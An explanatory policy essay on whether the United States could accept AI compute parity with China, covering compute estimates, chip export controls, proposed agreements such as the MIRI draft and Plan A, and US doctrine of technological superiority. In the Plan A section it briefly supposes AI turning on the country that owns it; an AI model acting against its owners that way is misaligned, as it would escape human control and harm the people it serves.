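# Could the United States accept AI compute parity with China? The domestic politics

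## What would it mean to concede AI compute parity with China?

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from data centres that each hold thousands of specialised chips. The United States has the most compute of any country and China has the second most. The ratio between the two is the American compute lead. Compute parity would be a ratio of one to one, whether it existed in practice or was set as a rule in a treaty. A narrowed lead would be a smaller ratio that American policy had deliberately allowed, with the United States still ahead.

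An AI system also depends on data, algorithms and skilled engineers, but chips are much harder to copy. Astral Codex Ten's 2025 blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that advances in training methods soon pass from one country to the other, through diffusion or theft, so the quality of each side's models depends mainly on how much compute it has.

The chips are scarce because very few firms can make them. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, describes the supply chain. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others design chips, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the advanced ones. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Output grows only as fast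 as the slowest of these suppliers, and in late 2025 the slowest were probably the memory makers. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard for comparison, cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a leading AI project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips.

This concentration gives Washington leverage. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Sellers of controlled chips need an export licence, the Commerce Department's permission to sell to a given foreign buyer. The United States and several allies also restrict exports of chipmaking machines and memory. American officials defend these controls on security grounds. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, calls keeping advanced chips from China "a national security issue", and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan says that denying such chips to adversaries stops them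 from developing "novel military capabilities". Both statements appear in the Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a page that campaigns for tighter enforcement.

The view that compute is what China lacks also has good support outside government. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories are short of compute because of the export controls and because they have less money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan traced the shortage of Chinese-made chips to the factories, which cannot buy ASML's best machines. Instead, they print each layer in several passes on older equipment, which ruins many chips and raises the cost of the rest.

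Chan does not think that the controls decide who wins. Chinese laboratories are still several months or more behind American ones, but efficient methods, smuggled chips and computers rented abroad have helped them stay that close, and the controls have pushed Beijing to build its own chip industry faster. But a compute lead is useful for more than building the best model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would catch up that year, which Chan says they did not. It also argued that the United States would keep an economic and strategic advantage even if they did, because it owned far more chips for running AI.

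### The balance at the end of 2026

The newest estimate is from October 2026, when Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to work out where AI chips end up. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States, about seven times as much as to China, whose share of about 10% includes the chips it makes itself.

The better-known figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China are older. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiled public information on some 500 large AI systems and added up their performance by country as of March 2025. The list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, though Pilz and colleagues believe the country shares are broadly representative. Campaigners, including the Center for AI Safety, still quote the figures without a date.

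The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Pilz and colleagues counted known machines and Epoch AI traced shipments. The difference between them therefore does not show that China lost a third of its share in a year and a half. China's share may still have fallen. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies' share of world compute has declined over time. Any such figure also goes out of date quickly, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

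Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, based partly on satellite images. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a chip half as fast counts as half.) The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about fourteen times that capacity. China also gets less computing power for its money. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, while the first Colossus, which had 200,000 H100-class chips in March 2025, needed about $7 billion of hardware. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same costs.

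### Why the published ratios differ

Other writers put the lead at 10 to 1 or much higher. They are mostly counting something else, such as the chips each country's companies own or the chips produced in a year. Epoch AI has compared annual production for Huawei and Nvidia.

| What the estimate counts | Date | United States to China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers by location, in 16-bit arithmetic | March 2025 | 5 to 1 | Pilz and colleagues |
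| The same machines in H100-equivalents | March 2025 | nearly 8 to 1 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Chips by the country where they end up | 2022 to October 2026 | 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Total operations per second | 2025 | 10 to 1 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Chips by owner: five American companies against all Chinese ones | end of 2025 | about 14 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| One year's output: Nvidia against Huawei | 2026 | about 25 to 1 | Epoch AI |

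Pilz and colleagues got two ratios out of one list because AI chips can trade precision for speed. As a rough rule, a chip works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. At 16 bits the American machines came to about five times the Chinese total. The H100-equivalent credits each chip with its speed in the lowest precision that it supports and divides by the H100's speed at 8 bits, and on that basis the totals were 850,000 and 110,000. A chip that cannot work at 8 bits loses about half its weight in the conversion, and presumably more of the Chinese machines had such chips. (The paper calls the result "almost 9 times"; its rounded totals give 7.7.)

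The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total compute. Adding it would raise China's share from just over 5% to between 7% and 8%, closer to the 10% from customs records. Neither the ownership count nor the smuggling estimate includes computers that Chinese firms rent in other countries, which Epoch AI notes American rules generally allow.

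Comparing production gives the most lopsided ratio because it leaves out the chips China has imported. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, a ratio of about 4 to 1. But the average Nvidia chip does six or seven times as much arithmetic, so in H100-equivalents the totals are 880,000 and 23 million, or about 26 to 1. Nvidia sells to the whole world, so this ratio between two companies is a poor measure of how much compute each country has.

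These figures all use chips' rated performance, but actual performance also depends on memory, the links between chips, and software. Epoch AI judges Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's, so adjusting for these factors would probably widen the American lead. However, Huawei's newest chip may match Nvidia's in memory bandwidth per dollar, and memory bandwidth limits some of the work of running a model.

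The round figure of 10 to 1 has the least support. Astral Codex Ten gives it as the ratio of total operations per second but does not show the calculation. A separate 10 to 1 ratio later in the essay comes from a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add during 2026. The United States would add 10 times as much as China if smuggling continued, and 31 times as much if it stopped.

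All estimates of China's AI compute are partly guesswork. The Federal Reserve (2026), which has used Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because outsiders see so little of the country's computing infrastructure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* can only express hope that the American government has a credible secret estimate.

Negotiators would have to choose one of these measures, and their choice would determine what parity meant in practice. With the chips that Nvidia and Huawei are making in 2026, equal numbers of chips would give the United States six or seven times China's compute. Equal electric power would also favour the United States. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data and puts China's share at about 11% in gigawatts, double its share in computing power, presumably because Chinese chips do less computing per watt.

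### Three kinds of concession

The largest concession would be an agreement that explicitly calls for parity. If smuggled chips are a third of the Chinese total, China had something like 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the United States had about 14 million, a ratio of 7 to 1. Even if American companies then stopped buying chips, Huawei would need more than a decade to close the gap at its 2026 rate of 880,000 a year. Other Chinese chipmakers and any growth in Huawei's output would shorten that, but parity within one presidential term would still require the United States to sell China millions of chips or retire millions of its own.

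After signing such a treaty, a president would need the approval of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify it. Both chambers would probably have to pass legislation as well, because a ceiling on American compute would have to bind companies by law. Unlike the missiles of the Cold War, which belonged to governments, most compute belongs to companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

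An agreement that only narrowed the American lead would be a smaller concession than parity. The two governments might set a ceiling that only American companies were near, or Washington might loosen chip controls in exchange for inspections, and the compute ratio would fall from 7 to 1 to, say, 3 to 1. Several published proposals for AI agreements would have a similar effect. A mutual freeze is harder to classify. It would keep the ratio constant, but opponents in Washington could still call it a concession because the American lead has been growing.

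The legal form of such an agreement determines whose consent it needs. A treaty needs the Senate's consent, while a congressional-executive agreement needs ordinary majorities in both chambers. The president can use his own constitutional authority to make a sole executive agreement or a political commitment, which is not legally binding. In each case, the Commerce Department would carry out any change in chip licences.

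Washington can also narrow the lead without an agreement. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules for chip exports under the president's direction, and Congress does not have to vote on them. The Trump administration took this route in December 2025, when it agreed to license sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip less powerful than the company's best. Looser rules narrow the lead only once China buys the chips. According to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not yet bought any of the chips that the looser rules allowed.

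Large chip sales to China would greatly reduce the American compute advantage. Astral Codex Ten cites an Institute for Progress calculation that selling China a chip under discussion in 2025, then the best value on the market, would have cut the American advantage in newly added compute to about 2 to 1. In the most aggressive export scenario, China came out ahead. Congress can stop such sales only by passing a law. Members have drafted bills including the GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the Institute for Progress describes as part of a bipartisan effort to put American chip buyers first.

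No American official appears to have proposed compute parity, though a private suggestion might leave no trace. Stated policy is at odds with it. The Institute for Progress described the administration's export strategy before the H200 decision as one that "seeks to deny powerful AI compute to strategic rivals", and judged that selling such chips in quantity would depart substantially from that strategy. The H200 licences are a step towards a narrower American lead, but they fall far short of an offer of parity.

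Cold War arms control offers a precedent for equal limits. SALT II, signed in 1979, set the same total of missile launchers and bombers for both superpowers, but its American critics believed the equal totals hid a Soviet advantage. They would have seen real parity as an improvement. A compute treaty with equal limits would instead start from an American lead of about 7 to 1, and the president who sent it to the Senate would have to explain why the country should give up that lead.

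## Which proposed AI agreements would shrink the American compute lead?

An agreement with China to limit AI could cut American compute in half or leave every chip in place, depending on what it limits. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. The ratio in Epoch AI's customs data is 7 to 1, but 10 to 1 makes the arithmetic simpler.

| Design | United States | China | Ratio | What opponents could call a concession |
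|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 | America gives up far more growth than China does |
| Equal national caps of 50 | 50 | 10, rising to 50 | 5 to 1, then 1 to 1 | America scraps half its compute while China builds |
| Fixed ratio, here 8 to 1 | 100 or more | an eighth of the American total | 8 to 1 | China gets a guaranteed share |
| Equal ceiling on the largest training run | 100 or more | 10 or more | no limit | The lead no longer buys bigger models |
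| Mutual pause on development | 100 or more | 10 or more | no limit | China gets time to catch up |

### How each design would work

A freeze would not require either country to give up chips, but it would stop both from expanding. If each would otherwise have doubled its compute, the gap between them would have grown from 90 units to 180. Opponents could therefore say that the freeze denied the United States 100 units and China only 10. If negotiators froze the number of chips instead of their computing power, each side could replace old chips with better ones. The American lead would then probably grow, because American companies can buy Nvidia's best chips and Chinese companies cannot.

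Equal caps of 50 would make the United States shut down 50 of its 100 units and let China add 40 to its 10. If those 10 units stand for China's real total at the end of 2025, Huawei would need about nine years to make the other 40 at its 2026 rate. The American lead would fall to 5 to 1 as soon as the United States complied, but parity would take years unless American companies sold China the chips they could no longer use. The level of the caps matters as much as whether they are equal. With caps of 100, the United States would not have to shut down any chips, though China could still grow its compute tenfold.

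A fixed ratio lets both countries' compute totals grow together. If the United States has 100 units today, a ratio of 8 to 1 would allow China 12.5, rising to 25 once the United States reached 200. Opponents could object that every new American data centre would raise China's allowance. But China could not build faster than the ratio allowed, however good its factories became.

A ceiling on training runs limits the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that anyone may spend on training one model. It does not limit how many chips a country has. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing capacity, China has 10, and the largest permitted run takes 5 units three months. The United States could carry out twenty such runs at once and China two, and American companies could also serve many more customers. But no American company could train a model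 with more compute than a Chinese company could use. Without the ceiling, an American project with 50 units could put ten times as much compute into a single model in the same three months. An opponent could fairly argue that the United States would keep its chips but lose much of their value.

A mutual pause, which some senators have called for, would temporarily stop work on more capable models. It need not cover chips, so the American compute lead could grow during the pause. Opponents would say that China would use the time to catch up. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), a defence think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in models and hardware and gains if it speeds up while everyone else slows down. It also argues that count-and-cap limits suit weapons but not AI, which it regards as a general-purpose technology whose development depends on chips, factories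 and talent.

A slowdown is the design closest to current diplomacy. Before the US-China talks planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, wrote that nobody should expect a treaty but that the two sides should start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests parallel restraint, in which each country adopts a policy for its own reasons and announces it alongside the other, as both did when they promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Brookings lists how such talks would relate to chip export controls as an unsettled question.

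### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a detailed draft agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. Of the designs in the table, it most resembles the equal ceiling on training, but it would set the ceiling very low and also ban much AI research.

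The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times that much. By the paper's figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach the limit in under three hours, so the largest American data centres would have little use in training. Smaller runs, down to 10^22 FLOP, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. That clause would give an opponent in the Senate a strong argument, because it would let Beijing block an American company's training run on American soil.

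Private owners would keep their chips, but within 120 days each country would have to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and open it to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

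The chip articles give neither country a quota, so the ratio in the example would still be 100 to 10 on the first day. Trade could then change it, because chip sales between members would carry a presumption of approval, which would reverse much of current American export policy. If American companies kept their own total at 100 and sold China 5 units a year, the ratio would be 100 to 25 after three years. Sales of chipmaking machines, however, would need the consent of both governments, so Washington could keep withholding the equipment that China's factories lack. The coalition could also cap the world's output of AI chips, allowing for replacements and modest expansion, but only if both governments agreed.

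To leave the agreement, a country would have to give a year's notice and then remove or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Under this rule, the United States would lose 100 units of compute and China would lose 10. An American president who regretted the agreement therefore could not legally regain the old lead by withdrawing.

Scher and colleagues write that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", which they consider justified to avoid extinction, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. In their judgement, neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They therefore outline a slower route. It starts with joint declarations, secure channels between officials and confidential exchanges about data centres, none of which would change the ratio of American to Chinese compute.

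A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but replaces the US-China council with a fifteen-country council that would decide most matters by majority vote. The United States would have no veto, so this version would probably be even harder to get through the Senate.

### Plan A

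The most prominent proposal of 2026 would let AI development continue under joint supervision. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* in July. *AI 2040* describes Plan A, the group's recommended course for governments, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, explains how the plan would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Both would then observe the same limit on how capable AI systems may be and raise it together. In the example, China could use its 10 units to train models as capable as those America trains on 100. Astral Codex Ten says China might accept partly because it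 is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". American opponents could object to the plan for nearly the same reason, that a tie would favour China.

Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the leading power would be restraining itself to get a deal, and that letting other countries catch up was part of the purpose. He considers this sacrifice worthwhile because AI, unlike a nuclear arsenal, could turn on the country that owns it or help a president become a dictator.

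The plan offers some protection if the deal fails. Both countries would destroy the data centres they had built since signing, so a new race would start from roughly the old position. If the United States had reached 300 units by then and China 200, the United States would destroy 200 and China 190, returning the ratio to 10 to 1. This would answer much of the American objection, if China could be relied on to destroy its data centres while the agreement was collapsing.

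Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the scenario's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of failing or being badly damaged within ten years. He also objects that the scenario assumes the political change on which everything else depends. According to Rodriguez and Cox, *AI 2040* puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%.

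Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One rule he suggests would reserve 80% of compute for serving customers and leave 20% for research. If the United States had 100 units of compute and China had 10, American laboratories could use at most 20 units for research, while China could use all 10 until it adopted the rule. On paper, a 10-to-1 American lead in research compute would shrink to 2-to-1 without any Chinese concession. Kokotajlo responds that Chinese progress depends largely on copying American progress, so slowing American research would slow China too. He may be right, but Congress would have to act before China did, on the basis of a forecast.

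Another version of Plan A comes closer to a freeze. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a staff member of Lightcone, which worked on the scenario, preferred to restrict the supply of compute heavily and let research on algorithms continue. He thought this could gain 15 to 30 years. Whether this narrowed the American lead would depend on who received the few chips still being made.

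### Target ratios for chip exports

No published draft agreement appears to include a US-China compute ratio or quota. The proposals that contain a number are about export policy, which Washington sets by itself.

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed in an August 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the department license chips so that China's total compute stayed at or below 10% of the American total. The limit would count both the chips China makes and those it buys. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025), presented the rule as a way to secure lasting American dominance.

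In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) would accept a slightly smaller lead. Both work at the Carnegie Endowment, and Phillips-Robins advised the Biden administration's commerce secretary on export controls. They assume the Trump administration will sell chips to China and ask how it can do so without losing the lead. They estimate that the lead is now between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and suggest aiming for about 8 or 9 to 1.

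Under their policy, the United States would sell only chips about as good as those China can already make in commercial quantities, so that improvements at Nvidia would not automatically pass to Chinese buyers. It would also limit the number sold, because enough mediocre chips can do the work of fewer good ones. In the example, a target of 9 to 1 allows China about 11 units and a target of 8 to 1 allows 12.5, so China could add at most 2.5 units from all sources. They consider the administration's existing cap on H200 sales, half the number sold in the United States, too generous.

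Any such target would be hard to apply because China's total is uncertain. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Trump administration expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Moolenaar proposes that the intelligence agencies make a yearly estimate, but Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that the agencies are equipped for such commercial work. One wrong estimate could also release a year's worth of chips, which would then run for several years.

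The choice of measure could by itself decide whether the United States sells chips to China. Epoch AI's count by country puts the lead at 7 to 1, which is already below both targets, so the United States should sell China nothing. If the chips are counted by owner instead, Epoch AI puts the lead at about 14 to 1, and the United States could sell China many chips and still satisfy even Moolenaar. In talks on a fixed ratio, China would argue for the measure that made its own total look smallest.

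### Would a freeze be easier to sell than equal caps?

In Washington it almost certainly would. In the example, a freeze locks in exactly the 10 to 1 ratio that Moolenaar wants as a minimum, and it does not require the government to shut down any company's property. Equal caps would be very hard to reconcile with his views. In a second letter to Lutnick, in December 2025, the House Select Committee on China (2025) called total compute "the single most decisive factor in advanced AI development". Some of the industry would also oppose equal caps. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a leading American laboratory, calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party.

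Cheating would also matter less under a freeze. If the United States were frozen at 100 units and China at 10, China would have to hide more than 90 to overtake it. If both countries were capped at 50, a single hidden unit would put China ahead. Plan A estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of chips, which at that cap is less than one unit. That margin would have little military value, but a senator could call it Chinese superiority.

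A freeze would still face strong opposition. Moolenaar's rule restrains only China, whereas a freeze would also stop American companies from building. Anyone who agrees with NIPP that the contest is over industrial capacity would see little reason for the United States to stop building while it is ahead.

Beijing probably has the opposite preference. A freeze would fix China's compute at a tenth of America's just as China's own chip industry is expanding. It would also lack the enforced parity that might attract China to Plan A. Xi Jinping has urged the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite in support of numerical limits, is a discouraging precedent. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United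 States, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

China might accept a freeze if it expected to fall further behind without one, or if it came to fear advanced AI as much as MIRI does. Otherwise the United States would probably have to offer something in return, such as freezing its own compute at 100 units while letting China grow to 30. No American company would have to give up any chips, but the American lead would shrink to about 3 to 1, which opponents could attack as a concession.

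An equal ceiling on training may be easier for both governments to accept. Perry World House describes China's leading developers as less focused than American ones on human-level AI, and the Chinese government as treating AI mainly as a means to economic growth. A country with those aims needs chips to run models across its industries, and a training ceiling, unlike a freeze, would not deny it more of them. The US administration could tell the Senate that the country had kept all 100 units. Opponents would correctly reply that Chinese models could now be as large as American ones.

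## Why does US defence policy insist on technological superiority?

Opponents of compute parity who object that Chinese models could become as large as American ones can appeal to seventy years of defence policy. Since the early 1950s, American planners have counted on better technology to make up for smaller forces. The United States has promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia, and a war over one of them would take place close to the enemy and an ocean away from America. The enemy would probably have more troops and weapons there. Matching those numbers would cost more than the country has been willing to pay, so American forces need weapons good enough to deter or defeat a larger enemy.

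### Nuclear weapons against Soviet numbers

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, the Soviet army in Europe was far larger than the Western forces facing it. He reckoned that the United States and its NATO allies would need 92 divisions to have any chance of stopping 175 Soviet ones, according to Robert Work, a deputy secretary of defence, in *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work and Palomeros, 2015). Europe was still rebuilding and Washington was trying to balance its budget, so Eisenhower cut troops and relied on nuclear weapons, in which the United States had a large lead.

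The National Security Council (1953) set out this policy in a secret paper, NSC 162/2. It aimed to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy. The Soviet Union was spending about a sixth of its national product on its military, and the council did not want to do the same. Instead, it chose to threaten "massive retaliatory damage" and to treat nuclear weapons in wartime "as available for use as other munitions". John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, announced the threat in 1954. According to *U.S. announces policy of "massive retaliation" against Communist aggressors* (2009), he argued that the communists hoped to bankrupt the United States by overextending its forces.

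Allies were part of the reasoning from the start. American bombers needed foreign bases, and the council feared that allies who doubted American protection would turn neutral. It also listed Formosa (now Taiwan) among the places where an attack would probably compel the United States to respond with force.

The council foresaw that the advantage would end once both sides had plenty of nuclear weapons. Neither could then prevent the other from retaliating, so the threat of all-out war would do less to deter a local attack. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up, and the US threat was no longer credible.

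### The offset strategy of Brown and Perry

Harold Brown, defence secretary from 1977 to 1981, and William Perry, his head of research, looked for an advantage that did not depend on nuclear weapons. Perry explained their "offset strategy" at a December 1980 hearing, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Impact of Technology on Military Manpower Requirements, Readiness and Operations* (1980). Over the previous decade the Soviet Union had invested $240 billion more in military equipment than the United States had. To match Soviet forces weapon for weapon, the United States would have had to triple its weapons production and then double its peacetime army to operate the weapons. But it led the Soviet Union by five to ten years in microelectronics, computers and jet engines.

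The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had more than twice as many tanks as NATO. Perry quoted a common estimate that a force facing twice its own number needs weapons four times as effective. If the tanks were equally good, two Warsaw Pact tanks would be shooting at each NATO tank, but only one NATO tank would be shooting at every two Warsaw Pact tanks, so NATO would lose tanks four times as fast in proportion to the number it had.

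Perry focused on sensors that could find enemy forces in any weather, secure links to report their positions, satellite positioning, and missiles that would hit on the first shot, rather than on building a tank four times as good. Better information would also let a smaller air force concentrate its aircraft where they were needed, so that it would not be outnumbered in the fight.

Senator Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the hearing, supported the strategy but doubted that the Pentagon was carrying it out well. On average, only 56% of the Air Force's F-15 fighters and 53% of the Navy's F-14s were fit for a mission in 1979. He said that in too many areas the Americans led in the laboratory while the Soviets led in the equipment that troops had. Perry blamed many of the faults on old equipment.

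According to Work, the strategy succeeded. A 1982 test in New Mexico showed that missiles could scatter guided anti-tank weapons deep behind enemy lines, and by 1984 the Soviet general staff had concluded that such weapons could be as destructive as small nuclear ones. Work was promoting a new offset strategy when he gave this account, and no war with the Soviet Union tested the old one. The weapons did help the United States defeat Iraq in 1991.

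After that war the aim changed. Perry said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Perry on Precision Strike* that the Pentagon now called its approach "force dominance". US forces were about the same size as those of opponents such as Iraq, Iran and North Korea, but the United States still wanted to dominate the battlefield. Planners had first used technology to compensate for a weakness, and now they wanted technological superiority for its own sake.

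### The Third Offset

By 2014 the Pentagon thought it was losing this superiority. That November, Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a programme, which officials called the Third Offset, to restore it. The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014) lists robotics, autonomous systems and big data among the technologies he hoped to use. Hagel acknowledged that the Defense Department did not dominate these fields and would have to ask businesses and universities for help.

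Work gave the reasons two months later. China's defence budget had grown by double digits in nearly every year of the past decade, and rivals were stealing American designs by hacking. American forces "fight away games", he said, so they have to project power across oceans. If allies and opponents doubted that they could, alliances would weaken and deterrence would fail.

### From weapons to chips

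Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, applied the doctrine to chips in September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that export controls had followed a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The chip controls followed in October.

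This change makes a compute agreement much harder to reach. Under a sliding scale, the United States can let China have better chips whenever US chips improve. Sullivan's rule requires as large a lead as possible, so a lead of 7 to 1 would be a failure if 10 to 1 were achievable. Moolenaar's export target of 10 to 1 is closer to the older policy, because it sets a lead that would be enough.

Sullivan's main reason was that progress in computing speeds up progress in almost every other field, including weapons. He had also seen the effect of restrictions on Russia, which he said was taking chips from dishwashers for its military equipment. He now thought export controls could wear down an opponent's forces over time, as well as keep technology from it.

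Later policy kept the same aim but stated it in stronger terms. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 committed the government to leading the world in safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Trump's executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. His AI Action Plan that July opened with his statement that "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance was a national security imperative.

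The administration repeated the claim in talks with China. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI, and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview after the trip that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

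American strategists call something a "vital interest" if the country might go to war to protect it, and they have usually applied the term to places. Harold Brown, asked after he left office where the United States had such interests outside Europe, named East Asia and the Persian Gulf (*Thoughts on Technology and National Security*). Official statements about AI now give a technological lead much the same importance.

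### Why the doctrine rules out equal caps

Taiwan is the hardest case for anyone proposing compute parity. It is about 100 miles from the Chinese coast and more than 6,000 miles from the American mainland. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, but its policy under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 is to keep the capacity to resist an attack on the island.

China could also replace its losses faster. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that China's manufacturing and defence industry is more than twice the size of America's and that its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. Most of those shipyards build commercial vessels. He also warned that the United States might run out of critical munitions within weeks. Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese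 laboratories and so has a commercial interest in the controls he recommends. But his argument closely follows Perry's. He argues that because China has the advantage in numbers, America needs an advantage China cannot easily copy, and he considers advanced chips the most important one Washington can control.

By Perry's rule, if China had three times as many ships and missiles in the area, American ones would need to be nine times as effective. Planners hope AI will provide part of that extra effectiveness by finding targets, directing drones and breaking into enemy networks. An equal cap on compute would give both sides the same means of making these improvements, and China would still have more ships.

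A cap would also block both of the ways Brown described for keeping a technological lead, which were doing more and holding technology back. He thought a country had to balance the two. He doubted that secrecy was enough, since China had once led the world in technology and lost that lead to a more open Europe. Under equal caps, American companies could not go past the limit, and withholding chips would only delay China in reaching it.

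Compute, unlike a missile launcher, has both civilian and military uses. The same data centre can be used to design drugs and to plan air strikes. An agreement therefore could not cap military compute alone unless inspectors could see what the chips were used for, and a cap on all compute would restrict the whole economy. Chhabra adds that China has an explicit policy, military-civil fusion, of passing commercial AI advances to its armed forces. An American senator could reasonably suspect that any Chinese chip might be used by China's military.

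But the civilian uses of compute also weaken the objection to a cap. The armed forces probably need only a small part of the country's chips, so the Pentagon could have all the compute it wanted under an equal cap if companies gave up some of theirs. A cap would do more harm by limiting training, because the best military systems may depend on the most capable commercial models. However, Chhabra himself says that America could build the best models and still lose if its companies and government were slow to use them. A country that had ten times its rival's compute but kept most of it out of its armed forces would have the kind of laboratory lead that Nunn complained about.

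### Was superiority ever necessary?

American policy has also sometimes aimed for less than superiority. Richard Nixon had campaigned for nuclear superiority, but soon after taking office in 1969 he said he preferred the word "sufficiency". It meant enough force to deter an attack and to keep the United States and its allies from being coerced, whatever the size of the Soviet arsenal. In 1974 his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, adopted the goal of "essential equivalence". The Soviet Union could lead on some measures and the United States on others, as long as the overall balance was equal and looked equal.

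In Moscow in 1974, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's secretary of state, questioned whether a lead in nuclear weapons had any use when the numbers were so high. "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" he asked. He was defending his plan for a new agreement with the Soviet Union, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger's Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, objected that the plan left the Soviet Union ahead in throw-weight, the weight of warheads and guidance equipment its missiles could carry. The same complaint later hurt the SALT II treaty.

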